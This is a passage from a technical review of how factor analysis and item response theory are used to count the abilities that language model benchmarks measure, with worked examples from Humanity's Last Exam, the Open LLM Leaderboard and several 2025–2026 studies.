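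Parallel analysis also needs many respondents. In simulations with missing answers, it found the right number of components at least 95 percent of the time in all 36 conditions with 1,000 respondents, but in only 31 with 250 and 14 with 100 (*A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms*, 2020).

*Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* (Debelak and Tran, 2016) describes another objection, that a baseline with no factors is suitable for detecting one factor but not for detecting more. In the ten-item algebra test from earlier, the first eigenvalue is 3.7 and the other nine are 0.7 each. With unrelated items and a very large pool, every eigenvalue would be 1, so a second ability would have to raise the second eigenvalue from 0.7 to more than 1 before parallel analysis counted it.

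The remedy is to simulate data that contain the factors already found. Drasgow and Lissak proposed such a check for right-or-wrong items in 1983, and R Documentation's *Unidimensionality Check using Modified Parallel Analysis* describes a program that carries it out. The program simulates answers from a fitted one-ability model, by default 100 times, and compares the second eigenvalue of the real data with those of the simulated data. This avoids some of the problems that led *Performance of Parallel Analysis in Retrieving Unidimensionality* to conclude that ordinary parallel analysis is inappropriate for right-or-wrong items that measure one ability. In that study, the results of ordinary parallel analysis depended considerably on sample size, the items' discrimination and the type of correlation.

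No choice of baseline can reveal an ability that is too weak to show up in the eigenvalues. With 29 models and 428 items, random-matrix theory implies that a group factor does not show up if its squared loadings add up to less than about 3.9, the square root of 428/28. If 18 engineering items each had a loading of 0.4 on an ability of their own, their squared loadings would add up to only 2.9.

### Tetrachoric correlations

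Plain correlations between right-or-wrong items depend on the items' pass rates, which can make one ability look like several. Suppose one ability accounts for all the answers and every pair of items has a tetrachoric correlation of 0.50. Two items with pass rates of 90 percent then have a plain correlation of 0.25, but items with pass rates of 90 and 10 percent have one of only 0.10. Items of similar difficulty correlate more strongly, so a factor analysis can find separate "easy" and "hard" abilities.

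Tetrachoric correlations remove this effect if the hidden quantities are normally distributed, as the method assumes. The program first sets a threshold for each item from its pass rate. For each pair of items, it then counts the models that passed both, only the first, only the second, and neither. It finds the correlation that makes these four counts most likely.

In a small pool, the four counts contain very little information. Suppose 5 of 29 models pass each of two items. The estimated tetrachoric correlation is about 0.49 if two models pass both items, about 0.07 if one does, and −1 if none does. When the items are unrelated, there is about a 36 percent chance that no model passes both. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) explains that the information is greatest when answers split evenly between "yes" and "no", and shrinks as they approach all "yes" or all "no".

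Estimating each pair separately can also produce sets of correlations that no real data could have. For example, if items A and B correlate at 0.9, and B and C also correlate at 0.9, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or higher, but separate estimates could put that correlation at 0.2. The resulting matrix is indefinite: it has an eigenvalue of −0.18, which would mean that some weighted sum of the items has a negative variance.

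Smoothing algorithms replace an indefinite matrix with a similar valid one. Some find the closest valid matrix, changing every entry slightly, while others change a few entries by larger amounts. In simulations, Debelak and Tran found that parallel analysis of principal components was the most accurate method they tried, with either smoothed tetrachoric-type correlations or plain ones. But smoothing adds no information about the items. An older comparison, *Three approaches to determining the dimensionality of binary items*, found that eigenvalues of plain covariances were a better guide than eigenvalues of tetrachoric correlations.

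### Confirmatory factor analysis and its fit indices

In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides in advance which items depend on which factors. The program estimates the loadings and calculates the correlations that they imply. Fit indices then measure how far these are from the observed correlations. Three are common:

- The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the implied one. By convention, values below about 0.08 are good.
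- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))], where χ² (chi-squared) measures the total misfit, df is the number of degrees of freedom and N is the number of respondents. Values below about 0.06 are good.
- The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀), where the zeros denote a model in which no items are correlated. Values above about 0.95 are good.

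For example, a one-factor model of ten items has 35 degrees of freedom, and a model with no correlations has 45. If data from 200 people give a χ² of 70 for the one-factor model and 745 for the model with no correlations, the RMSEA is 0.07, which is slightly poor, and the CFI is 0.95, which is borderline good. An analyst would have to choose between them.

The effect of a small pool of models is clearest in the SRMR. In the earlier ten-item test with two related abilities, fitting one factor gives an SRMR of 0.16, twice the conventional limit. But a ten-item test that measures exactly one ability would have an SRMR of about 0.14 by chance alone if only 29 models took it.

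*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* compares results from a small and a large pool of models on the philosophy questions in MMLU. A one-factor model had an SRMR of 0.53 with right-or-wrong answers from 79 models and 0.10 with answer probabilities from about 6,480 models. The first eigenvalue was 2.8 times the second in the small pool and 7.1 times in the large one. Some of the difference comes from the type of data. In a simulation with one ability, 100 models and 100 items, the first eigenvalue accounted for 49 percent of the variance with right-or-wrong answers and 100 percent with exact probabilities. An analyst who expects one ability to explain most of the variance could therefore reject unidimensionality in right-or-wrong data that satisfy it exactly.

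### When items outnumber models

With 29 models, each item is a column of 29 scores, and subtracting the item's average leaves only 28 that can vary freely. Given 28 items whose centred columns are linearly independent, the centred column of every other item is an exact weighted sum of theirs, whatever the item tests. The correlation matrix of 428 items therefore has at most 28 eigenvalues above zero. This redundancy comes from having few models and would disappear in a large enough pool.

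Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a factor model, needs the inverse of the observed correlation matrix and the logarithm of its determinant. Neither exists when the matrix has eigenvalues of zero, because its determinant is then zero. Other methods can still produce loadings, but the theory behind χ², and therefore behind the usual cut-offs for the RMSEA and CFI, assumes many more respondents than items. The 428 items form 91,378 pairs, whose correlations must be estimated from only 12,412 answers.

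Analysts can reduce the number of variables before they look for factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a one-ability model to each of their eight benchmarks and then factor-analysed the eight estimated abilities of 134 models. This approach gives a sensible ratio of models to variables, but it cannot detect two abilities within one benchmark. Even with only eight variables, one version of parallel analysis supported keeping two factors and another supported three.

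Alternatively, they can use methods designed for large matrices. Standard IRT fitting averages over an assumed distribution of ability. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) instead estimates each model's abilities as separate quantities, along with the item parameters. It does this for 4,272 models and 13,232 MMLU items. The method suits a pool of thousands of models, but 29 models are still too few to estimate an item's discrimination well.

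### Residual correlations

Analysts can also test local independence by checking whether the correlations left between items after removing one factor are close to zero. In the ten-item test with two related abilities, one factor predicts a correlation of 0.30 for every pair of items, so the leftover correlations are 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 for items on the same subject and 0.14 − 0.30 = −0.16 for items on different subjects. *Three approaches to determining the dimensionality of binary items* found that an index based on local independence was the most accurate of those it compared.

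With few models, the residual for each pair of items is mostly noise. Analysts can reduce the noise by averaging over thousands of pairs, but they have to average within groups of pairs, because positive and negative residuals cancel over the whole test. Most analysts group the pairs by the designers' subject labels. The averages are less precise than the number of pairs suggests, because all the residuals are computed from the same few models.

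### Predicting hidden answers

The last approach, which avoids correlations, is to hide some of the answers, as Paquin and Jain did with MMLU, and check whether a statistical model with one ability or several predicts them better. Extra abilities always improve the fit to the answers used for fitting, but they improve predictions of hidden answers only if they capture a real pattern. The usual measure is log-loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual answer. A log-loss of 0.47 corresponds to a typical probability of 63 percent, and 0.28 to 76 percent.

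Comparing one-ability and multi-ability models is only fair if the one-ability model is good. On HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues got a log-loss of 0.470 from a 2PL with one ability and about 0.28 from models with two to ten abilities. But the simpler Rasch model got 0.330, so the 2PL had evidently fitted noise in its discriminations. Adding a floor for guessing reduced the one-ability log-loss to 0.322, so most of the apparent gain from extra abilities came from choosing a poor one-ability model.

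Held-out answers are also a poor guide to the number of abilities. On HarmBench, the log-loss stayed between 0.282 and 0.287 for models with two to ten abilities. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each quantity it estimates, was better for the one-ability model with a guessing floor than for any of these nine models, although the one-ability model predicted held-out answers less well.

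Fitting several abilities can also get stuck on a poor solution. Stewart and colleagues ran each fit from twenty random starting points and kept the run that best fitted the visible answers. Choosing by the hidden answers would have biased the test in favour of models with more variable results.

Near-copies cause a different problem. If the analyst hides a model's answer but leaves a fine-tuned copy's answer visible, an extra ability can improve predictions just by distinguishing model families. Hiding all of a family's answers would not work, because the analyst could then no longer estimate those models' abilities. A practical compromise is to keep one model per family.

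Some analysts test predictions on items left out of the fitting. *Beyond Scores* (2026) labelled each maths question with the skills it requires, estimated 41 language models' abilities from 90 percent of the items and predicted answers to the rest. It measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a correctly answered item gets a higher predicted probability than an incorrectly answered one. The model with several abilities scored above 0.81, compared with 0.50 for standard IRT. Standard IRT had to score 0.50 because the comparison made it treat all unseen items as identical, which gives a language model the same chance on each. The result shows that the skill labels help predict which items are hard for a language model, but not that one ability is insufficient, because a one-ability model given each item's difficulty would also score above 0.50.

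### A worked case: Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions divided into eight subjects, such as mathematics, chemistry and engineering. Leaderboards often report a score for each subject. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) tests whether these subjects correspond to separate abilities.

Sharma and colleagues used the 513 multiple-choice questions that contain no images. Of 37 models, they kept the 29 that had valid answers to at least 95 percent of the questions. Removing the 85 questions that none of these models solved left a matrix of 29 models by 428 items. The average pass rate was 17 percent. The tetrachoric correlation matrix was indefinite, so they did not attempt a confirmatory factor analysis.

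In an earlier version of their study, Sharma and colleagues' main evidence was an omega hierarchical of 0.998. They calculated it from a fitted one-ability model, using a formula with no term for group factors. On a test this long, the formula gives a high value for almost any loadings, such as 0.98 for 428 loadings of 0.3. They replaced this figure with four other statistics in the revised paper.

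**Variance explained by subject.** Sharma and colleagues represented each item as a list of 29 right or wrong answers and reduced these lists to three principal components. They found that the subject labels explain 3.5 percent of the variation between items.

**Residual correlations.** They subtracted the correlations implied by a one-ability 2PL from the observed ones, then compared the residuals for pairs of items from the same subject with those for pairs from different subjects. The average residual was −0.462 for same-subject pairs and −0.466 for different-subject pairs, a difference of 0.016 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Both averages are far below zero partly because the implied correlations are on the tetrachoric scale and the observed ones are plain correlations. The formula that turned discriminations into loadings also overstates the loadings, because it is meant for a scale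 on which discriminations are about 1.7 times smaller.

Ability estimated separately in each of the four subjects with at least 50 items correlated with overall ability at 0.81 or higher. The correlation was lowest for mathematics.

Across the 28 pairs of subjects, the median rank correlation between the models' accuracy in one subject and their accuracy in the other was 0.43.

These numbers are hard to interpret on their own. A correlation of 0.81 could suggest that mathematics differs slightly from the rest, but the earlier version of the paper took it as evidence that the two were nearly the same. Sharma and colleagues therefore simulated the answers of 29 models to 428 items, assuming a single ability and using the difficulties and discriminations estimated from the real data. The simulated data had almost the same average item-rest correlation (0.29 and 0.30) and reliability (0.95 and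 0.96) as the real data.

| Statistic | Real data | Average with one ability | 5 percent cut-off | Percentile of real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by subject | 3.5% | 3.1% | above 4.2% | 75th |
| Residual difference (d) | 0.016 | 0.006 | above 0.047 | 65th |
| Lowest subject-overall correlation | 0.81 | 0.82 | – | 36th |
| Median correlation between subjects | 0.43 | 0.68 | – | 0.6th |

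The cut-off is the value that only 5 percent of the simulated one-ability datasets exceeded. In these datasets, the subject labels explained 3.1 percent of the variance on average, while randomly assigned labels would explain about 1.6 percent (7/427). The difference probably arises because subjects differ in difficulty and discrimination, which gives their items different patterns of answers even if all the items depend on the same ability.

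### What the tests could have detected

A test that fails to find separate abilities is informative only if it would usually have found them. Sharma and colleagues measured this by simulating data in which the subjects did depend on separate abilities. In one version, mathematics, physics, computing, engineering and chemistry shared one ability, and the other three subjects shared another. A second version used three abilities. They varied the correlation between the abilities and counted how often each statistic passed its cut-off, which is its power. The first number in each cell is for two abilities and the second for three:

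| Correlation between abilities | Variance explained by subject | Residual difference | Agreement between subjects | Lowest subject-overall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (one ability) | 5% / 5% | 5% / 5% | 5% / 5% | 5% / 5% |
| 0.9 | 37% / 33% | 26% / 37% | 13% / 14% | 9% / 12% |
| 0.8 | 79% / 79% | 55% / 72% | 26% / 31% | 21% / 17% |
| 0.7 | 97% / 97% | 72% / 87% | 50% / 56% | 37% / 57% |
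| 0.5 | 100% / 100% | 84% / 97% | 80% / 97% | 74% / 85% |

The variance explained by subject stays below its cut-off 95 percent of the time with one ability and 21 percent of the time with two abilities correlated at 0.8. The negative result is therefore 4.5 times as likely with one ability, which is reasonable evidence against two abilities correlated at 0.8. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance stays below the cut-off 63 percent of the time, so the result is only 1.5 times as likely with one ability and hardly helps to distinguish the two cases. The lowest subject-overall correlation has so little power that its agreement with the one-ability baseline adds almost no evidence.

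These results make it unlikely that this pool has separate abilities that follow the grouped subject labels and correlate at 0.8 or less, but they do not show that the subjects measure the same ability. If two abilities correlate at 0.9, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.45 across models, which could matter to someone choosing a model for chemistry. Paquin and Jain estimated a correlation of 0.965 between the two halves of MMLU, and 29 models are far too few to distinguish abilities that correlate that strongly.

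The results also depend on which models are included. When Sharma and colleagues added seven models with many missing answers, the subject labels explained 4.3 percent of the variance. This is just above the 4.2 percent cut-off, but they had calculated it for 29 models and did not repeat the simulation for 36.

### Why one statistic disagreed

Only 0.6 percent of the simulated one-ability datasets have a median correlation between subjects as low as the observed 0.43. Multiplying this probability by four, to correct for running four tests, still gives only 2.4 percent. A median of 0.43 is typical of two or three abilities that correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, but with abilities that distinct, the variance explained by subject would almost certainly have passed its cut-off. So none of the simulated structures accounts for both results.

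Sharma and colleagues conclude that items do not cluster by subject, although individual models' rankings shift somewhat from one subject to another. These results come from different statistics, one measuring how much items resemble each other and the other comparing the order of the models. Models might also have strengths in single subjects, a case the simulations with two or three broad groups did not cover.

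The baseline of 0.68 could also be too high. Sharma and colleagues drew the simulated abilities from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In the real pool, the middle 80 percent of the models are within 0.88 units of one another, while a few are much stronger or weaker. If those few account for much of the spread, most of the real models are bunched more closely than the simulated ones, so their order changes more by chance from subject to subject. Simulating with the estimated abilities would test this explanation.

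### Abilities that cut across the labels

All four statistics compare items or scores by subject, so they can only detect abilities that differ between subjects. Suppose a benchmark has eight subjects with 50 items each. In every subject, half the items require recall and half require calculation, the two abilities are unrelated, and each item has a loading of 0.7 on its own ability. Items then correlate about as strongly with items from other subjects (0.245 on average) as with items from their own (0.24). Scores on any two subjects correlate at 0.96 because every subject measures the same mixture of the two abilities. The benchmark would look unidimensional on all four statistics, although the two largest eigenvalues of its item correlation matrix are equal.

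Something similar could happen on Humanity's Last Exam. Its multiple-choice questions have 2 to 21 options, and some models may be better than others at eliminating wrong ones. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics would miss factors that cut across subjects.

Detecting such factors requires a statistic that doesn't use the labels, such as the second eigenvalue in Drasgow and Lissak's check. The simulated one-ability datasets can serve as its baseline. If the real second eigenvalue exceeded 95 percent of the simulated ones, that would be evidence of a second source of association between the items, whether or not that source matched the subjects. An analyst would then have to read the items that depend on it most to tell whether it was a skill, an answer format or a family of related models.

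## How many abilities language model benchmarks measure

Studies of the common abilities behind collections of benchmarks have found anywhere from one to eight. An early factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues in 2023 found three, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Later studies used far more models, but their counts still differ. Much of the difference comes from whether a study analyses each benchmark as one average score or as hundreds of separate items. Most of the rest comes from the choice of benchmarks, the choice of models and the rule for when to stop adding factors.

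### One factor behind benchmark averages

Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, fitted a single factor to two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ran the same benchmarks on open models that people submitted. The data covered 3,792 models for the first version and 1,543 for the second, which used six harder benchmarks. Federiakin analysed each model's average on each benchmark, because the questions outnumber the models. These are the loadings, with scores on the second version corrected for guessing:

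| First version | Loading | Second version | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 1.00 | BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 0.97 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 0.96 | MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.96 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations of a text) | 0.93 | GPQA (expert-level science) | 0.65 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.92 | IFEval (following exact instructions) | 0.59 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.74 | MATH (hardest competition problems) | 0.57 |
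| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.65 | MuSR (puzzles in long stories) | 0.55 |

The average squared loading is the share of variance that the factor explains, which is 77 percent for the first version and 54 percent for the second.

The two fit indices gave conflicting results for the first version. The SRMR was 0.054, which is good, but the RMSEA was 0.30, about five times the usual limit. The one-factor model mainly missed two relationships. It implied a correlation of about 0.61 between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, but the actual value was about 0.46. For MMLU and GSM8K, it implied 0.68, but the actual value was about 0.78. The SRMR averages the gaps over all 15 pairs of benchmarks, so two large ones hardly affect it. The RMSEA is much stricter when loadings are close to 1, because little unexplained variance remains and a gap of 0.15 is large by comparison.

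Federiakin concluded that all the benchmarks measure one general ability and that benchmarks with similar content have some extra connections. Federiakin did not fit a model with several factors, partly because the factors would probably have correlated at nearly 1. That argument is reasonable for the first version but weaker for the second, where the single factor leaves 58 to 70 percent of the variance in GPQA, IFEval, MATH and MuSR scores unexplained.

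In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found one factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The benchmarks covered science, coding, competition maths, long documents, following instructions, operating a computer terminal and serving customers. The factor explained 75 percent of the variance, and its loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam.

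They chose one factor by parallel analysis, which easily misses a second factor behind a strong first one. These loadings imply that the first eigenvalue is about 7.7, so the other nine add up to about 2.3. In the version of parallel analysis that compares ordinary eigenvalues, a second factor would be kept only if its eigenvalue were more than 1 of that 2.3.

Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the benchmarks are redundant, and they built three tests from neuropsychological tasks. In one, models complete a grid of abstract figures. Accuracy on this test correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which suggests that it measures an ability those benchmarks miss. But only ten models took the test, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about −0.57 to 0.68.

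### What averaging removes

An average can hide an ability that only one benchmark measures. Suppose six benchmarks have 100 items each, and every item loads 0.5 on a general ability and 0.5 on an ability specific to its benchmark. Two items from the same benchmark then correlate at 0.50, and two from different benchmarks correlate at 0.25. An item-level analysis with enough models would yield seven factors.

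If we first average the items within each benchmark, the six averages correlate with each other at about 0.50. One factor with loadings of 0.70 reproduces these correlations. Half of the variance in each average comes from the benchmark's own ability, but we cannot tell that ability from luck because each benchmark appears only once. With 100 items, luck accounts for only 1 percent of the variance.

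IFEval, one of the leaderboard's benchmarks, has about 500 prompts, so luck moves a model's score by only about two percentage points. Federiakin's factor leaves 65 percent of the variance in IFEval scores unexplained, and most of that must therefore come from lasting differences between models in how well they follow instructions. Finding one factor in benchmark averages is compatible with a single ability, but also with a general ability plus a separate one for every benchmark.

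### Six structures for one leaderboard

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared these possibilities using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual items. The models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the items came from the six benchmarks in its second version. Fitting every item at once was too demanding, so they repeatedly drew a sample of items from each benchmark, fitted each structure to the sample, and combined the results.

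They judged the structures by their RMSEA and by how well each one predicted hidden answers, measured with the AUC and the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual answer.

| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on hidden answers | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Six abilities that all depend on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
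| Six abilities with any correlations | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| General ability plus six unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| General ability plus six benchmark abilities with any correlations | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The bifactor model, which combines the general ability with six unrelated benchmark abilities, did best overall. It tied for the highest AUC, had the smallest average gap, and reproduced the correlations almost as well as any other structure. A single ability did fairly well, with an AUC of 0.90, but adding the benchmark abilities raised the AUC to about 0.95.

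A model with six unrelated abilities predicted hidden answers as well as the bifactor model did, but it had the worst RMSEA. It fit poorly because it falsely assumes that success on GPQA is unrelated to success on BBH, and so misses every correlation between benchmarks. It still predicted well because a language model's answers to other GPQA questions are enough to predict its answer to a hidden one.

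The last structure in the table has the opposite problem, with the best RMSEA but an AUC of only 0.77. Hardy and colleagues attribute this to its flexibility. A flexible structure can improve its RMSEA by fitting chance patterns in the data, but this distorts the estimated abilities and makes predictions of hidden answers worse.

They checked this by randomly reassigning items to benchmarks, keeping the number of items in each the same, and refitting the structures. The flexible structures still fitted well. If a structure fits about as well when GPQA questions are labelled as MuSR questions, its fit is little evidence that the benchmark labels describe real abilities.

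Flexibility probably doesn't explain the whole drop in AUC. It takes six numbers to describe how six abilities are related if they all depend on a general one, and 15 if they can have any correlations. Estimating nine more numbers from thousands of models should not lower the AUC from 0.94 to 0.73. Unstable estimates of the correlations are a more likely cause, in which case the low AUC is weak evidence about whether the benchmark abilities are related.

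Hardy and colleagues estimated the correlation that remained between each pair of items after fitting, and found that some correlations persisted under all six structures. Local independence therefore fails on this leaderboard even with seven abilities. In general, the structures underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks are related. The main exception was MuSR and IFEval, whose items were less related than the structures implied. Federiakin also found a correlation of −0.11 between these two benchmarks after removing the general factor.

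### Where the general ability comes from

The general ability in these data is closely tied to model size. In a regression by Hardy and colleagues, it rose by about one unit with each tenfold increase in parameters. The ability specific to MMLU-Pro rose by about half a unit, and the abilities specific to the other five benchmarks changed by between −0.08 and 0.13.

Training after the initial training on text had different effects. Models with a chat template, a fixed conversation format that usually goes with instruction tuning, were 1.8 units higher on the IFEval ability and 1.0 unit lower on the MuSR ability, although the MuSR effect was much less stable. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may slightly harm looser kinds of reasoning.

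A general factor that follows model size depends partly on which models are tested, like the one that appeared when weak and strong generations of models were mixed. Among models of similar size, the general factor would explain less of the variation in scores, and the benchmark abilities would explain more.

Hardy and colleagues also divided up the variance in the scores, using one score for each model on each benchmark:

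| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43% |
| Contributor | 9% |
| Architecture | 4% |
| Type of training or deployment | 2% |
| Combinations of these | 27% |
| Unexplained | 15% |

The share of variance due to the benchmark reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others for every model, which doesn't affect model rankings. Without that share, the contributor accounts for about 15 percent of the remaining variance. A contributor is the person or organisation that submitted the model, so this share covers differences in training data, computing power and tuning methods, as well as gaps in documentation. About 40 percent of the variance was linked to model size, but this figure comes from a separate calculation and can't be added to the contributor's share.

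Ranking models by general ability instead of the leaderboard average gave a similar order overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1 percent was still in the top 1 percent. About 90 percent of the models in the top tenth stayed there.

### How one analysis reached eight factors

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, also analysed average scores but found eight factors. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarising, answering questions about documents, detecting paraphrases, and legal and medical questions. For each task, they averaged scores over three prompts.

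One reason for the higher count is the number of tasks. A skill can form a group factor only if several tasks require it and so share variance, which is possible among 44 tasks but not among six benchmarks that each test something different. The factors did not always match the usual task categories. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tasks, but GPQA loaded on a factor that Maimon and colleagues named graduate-level reasoning, while TriviaQA loaded on one for understanding long documents.

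The number of factors a study finds also depends on its rule for counting them. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser criterion, which would find about 18 factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 unrelated tasks. They also aimed to explain 85 percent of the variance. The single factor found by Haznitrama and colleagues explained 75 percent, so it would not have met that target.

Maimon and colleagues also assumed that the factors are uncorrelated, which can hide a general ability. If tasks correlate at 0.60 within each of two groups and 0.40 between them, a general factor accounts for two thirds of the correlation within each group. But two uncorrelated factors reproduce the same correlations, with each task loading 0.72 on its own group's factor and 0.28 on the other. An analyst who looks only at the large loadings would therefore see two separate skills and miss the general ability.

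Some of the smaller factors could come from chance correlations in this pool of models. One, named precision and fidelity, combined a summarising task with maths problems. The 44 tasks form 946 pairs, and with 60 models we would expect the largest correlation among those pairs to be about 0.4 even if the tasks were unrelated. Maimon and colleagues describe the eight factors as a useful level of detail for their tasks, not as the one correct number.

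### Safety and reasoning in one collection

The Allen Institute for AI's *BenchMIRT* (2026) is a method for finding out what individual benchmark questions measure. It fits a version of IRT with several abilities to the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks came from a safety suite, and the other six came from the second Open LLM Leaderboard.

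The fitting procedure used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety, and the same two appeared when Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch. The table gives the correlation between models' scores on some of the benchmarks and their estimated abilities. Most safety benchmarks correlate negatively with safety under Ai2's signs, but the sign of a dimension is arbitrary, so I reversed the signs in the safety column.

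| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| WildJailbreak (attempts to get around safety training) | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ is a safety benchmark, but its scores have almost no relationship with the safety dimension. One question is about a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber. To answer it, a model has to keep track of who did what and rely on the evidence in the text. A model that fails could be prejudiced about age or could reason badly, and the correlations suggest that bad reasoning explains most of the differences between these models' scores.

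WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer security, and a model gets credit for not having that knowledge or not revealing it. Models that reason better know more of it, so they get lower scores. Better reasoning raises scores on BBQ, so averaging the two benchmarks would largely cancel out its effect.

Some benchmarks contain groups of questions that measure different things. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. Results on the harmful prompts follow the safety dimension, while results on the harmless prompts follow general reasoning more closely. A model that refused everything would get 89 percent of the prompts right but fail every harmless one. In HarmBench, results on direct requests and on requests inside a longer scenario both followed safety, but results on requests to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics,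 followed it much less.

Two dimensions were enough for Ai2 partly because its collection includes ten safety benchmarks, which make the contrast between safety and reasoning larger than any contrast within reasoning. The six leaderboard benchmarks still differ in how closely they follow the reasoning dimension. GPQA (0.81), IFEval (0.72), MATH (0.70) and MuSR (0.67) have the weakest connections to it, the same four in the same order as in Federiakin's analysis. Ai2's analysis has no separate dimension for what these benchmarks measure beyond general reasoning.

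BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79 percent of hidden answers, compared with 70 percent for a simpler method that assumes a language model does about as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. The simpler method ignores differences in question difficulty, so a statistical model with one ability that accounted for difficulty would also achieve some of the nine-point gain. For ranking language models on randomly chosen hidden questions, the plain average did slightly better than BenchMIRT.

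Ai2 also used the method to shorten the benchmarks, keeping a mix of easy and hard questions that best separated strong models from weak ones. A tenth of the questions, about 3,400, gave nearly the same results for the models' safety and reasoning abilities as the full set. But this comparison covers only those two abilities, so it would not reveal the loss of a third, such as following exact instructions. Ai2 also chose the questions using the same models and benchmarks it had used to fit the method. It warns that someone could use the question-level estimates to remove the most informative safety questions and leave a test that an unsafe model would pass.

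### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked whether the labels on benchmarks match the way models perform, and did not try to count abilities. Two benchmarks labeled as reasoning tests should rank models similarly, and they should agree more with each other than with a knowledge benchmark. Psychologists call these requirements convergent and discriminant validity.

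The study tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label. It then dropped four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four whose scores depended too much on the answer format, leaving 48.

Benchmarks with the same capability label agreed consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. Many pairs of benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias had correlations close to or below zero. A model's rank on one bias benchmark can therefore be almost useless for predicting its rank on another. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are bad, since safety may depend on the task, the user and the standard applied.

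The capability labels, by contrast, mostly did not separate the benchmarks into distinct groups. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. Only summarising was distinct from the other capabilities.

They checked these results on individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one Rasch-type model with a single ability for both, and another with a separate ability for each, and compared how well the two predicted hidden answers. A larger gain in AUC from separate abilities means that the benchmarks measure more different things:

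| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Modeling separate abilities helped less for a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks, so the labels "knowledge" and "reasoning" do not mark a boundary between abilities. It helped most for refusal benchmarks combined with over-refusal benchmarks, which reward models for answering harmless requests.

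That result could still reflect a single ability. Language models with high refusal scores tended to have low over-refusal scores. A Rasch-type model cannot represent this pattern with one ability, but a single factor with a negative loading can, as in the analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

The agreement between capability benchmarks also has more than one explanation. The 53 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so large differences in overall ability could hide smaller differences between skills. Suppose every capability benchmark has a correlation of 0.88 with a general ability. Two benchmarks with nothing else in common then correlate at 0.77. If two benchmarks with the same label correlate at 0.85, the difference of 0.08 looks negligible. But after we remove the general ability, those two benchmarks correlate at 0.34, while benchmarks with different labels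 correlate at about zero. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general ability and suggest doing so in future work.

#### The effect of scoring

Some benchmarks agreed because their designs were similar. Desai and colleagues found that race and gender bias scores from the same benchmark agreed more than gender bias scores from two different benchmarks did. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark produced model rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of refusal benchmarks with free-form answers.

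A regression then estimated how well a shared label and a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks. With three formats, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. With only two, scored by a language model or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the label coefficient fell to −0.058. Models that score well on one benchmark judged by a language model tend to score well on others, whatever the benchmarks are about.

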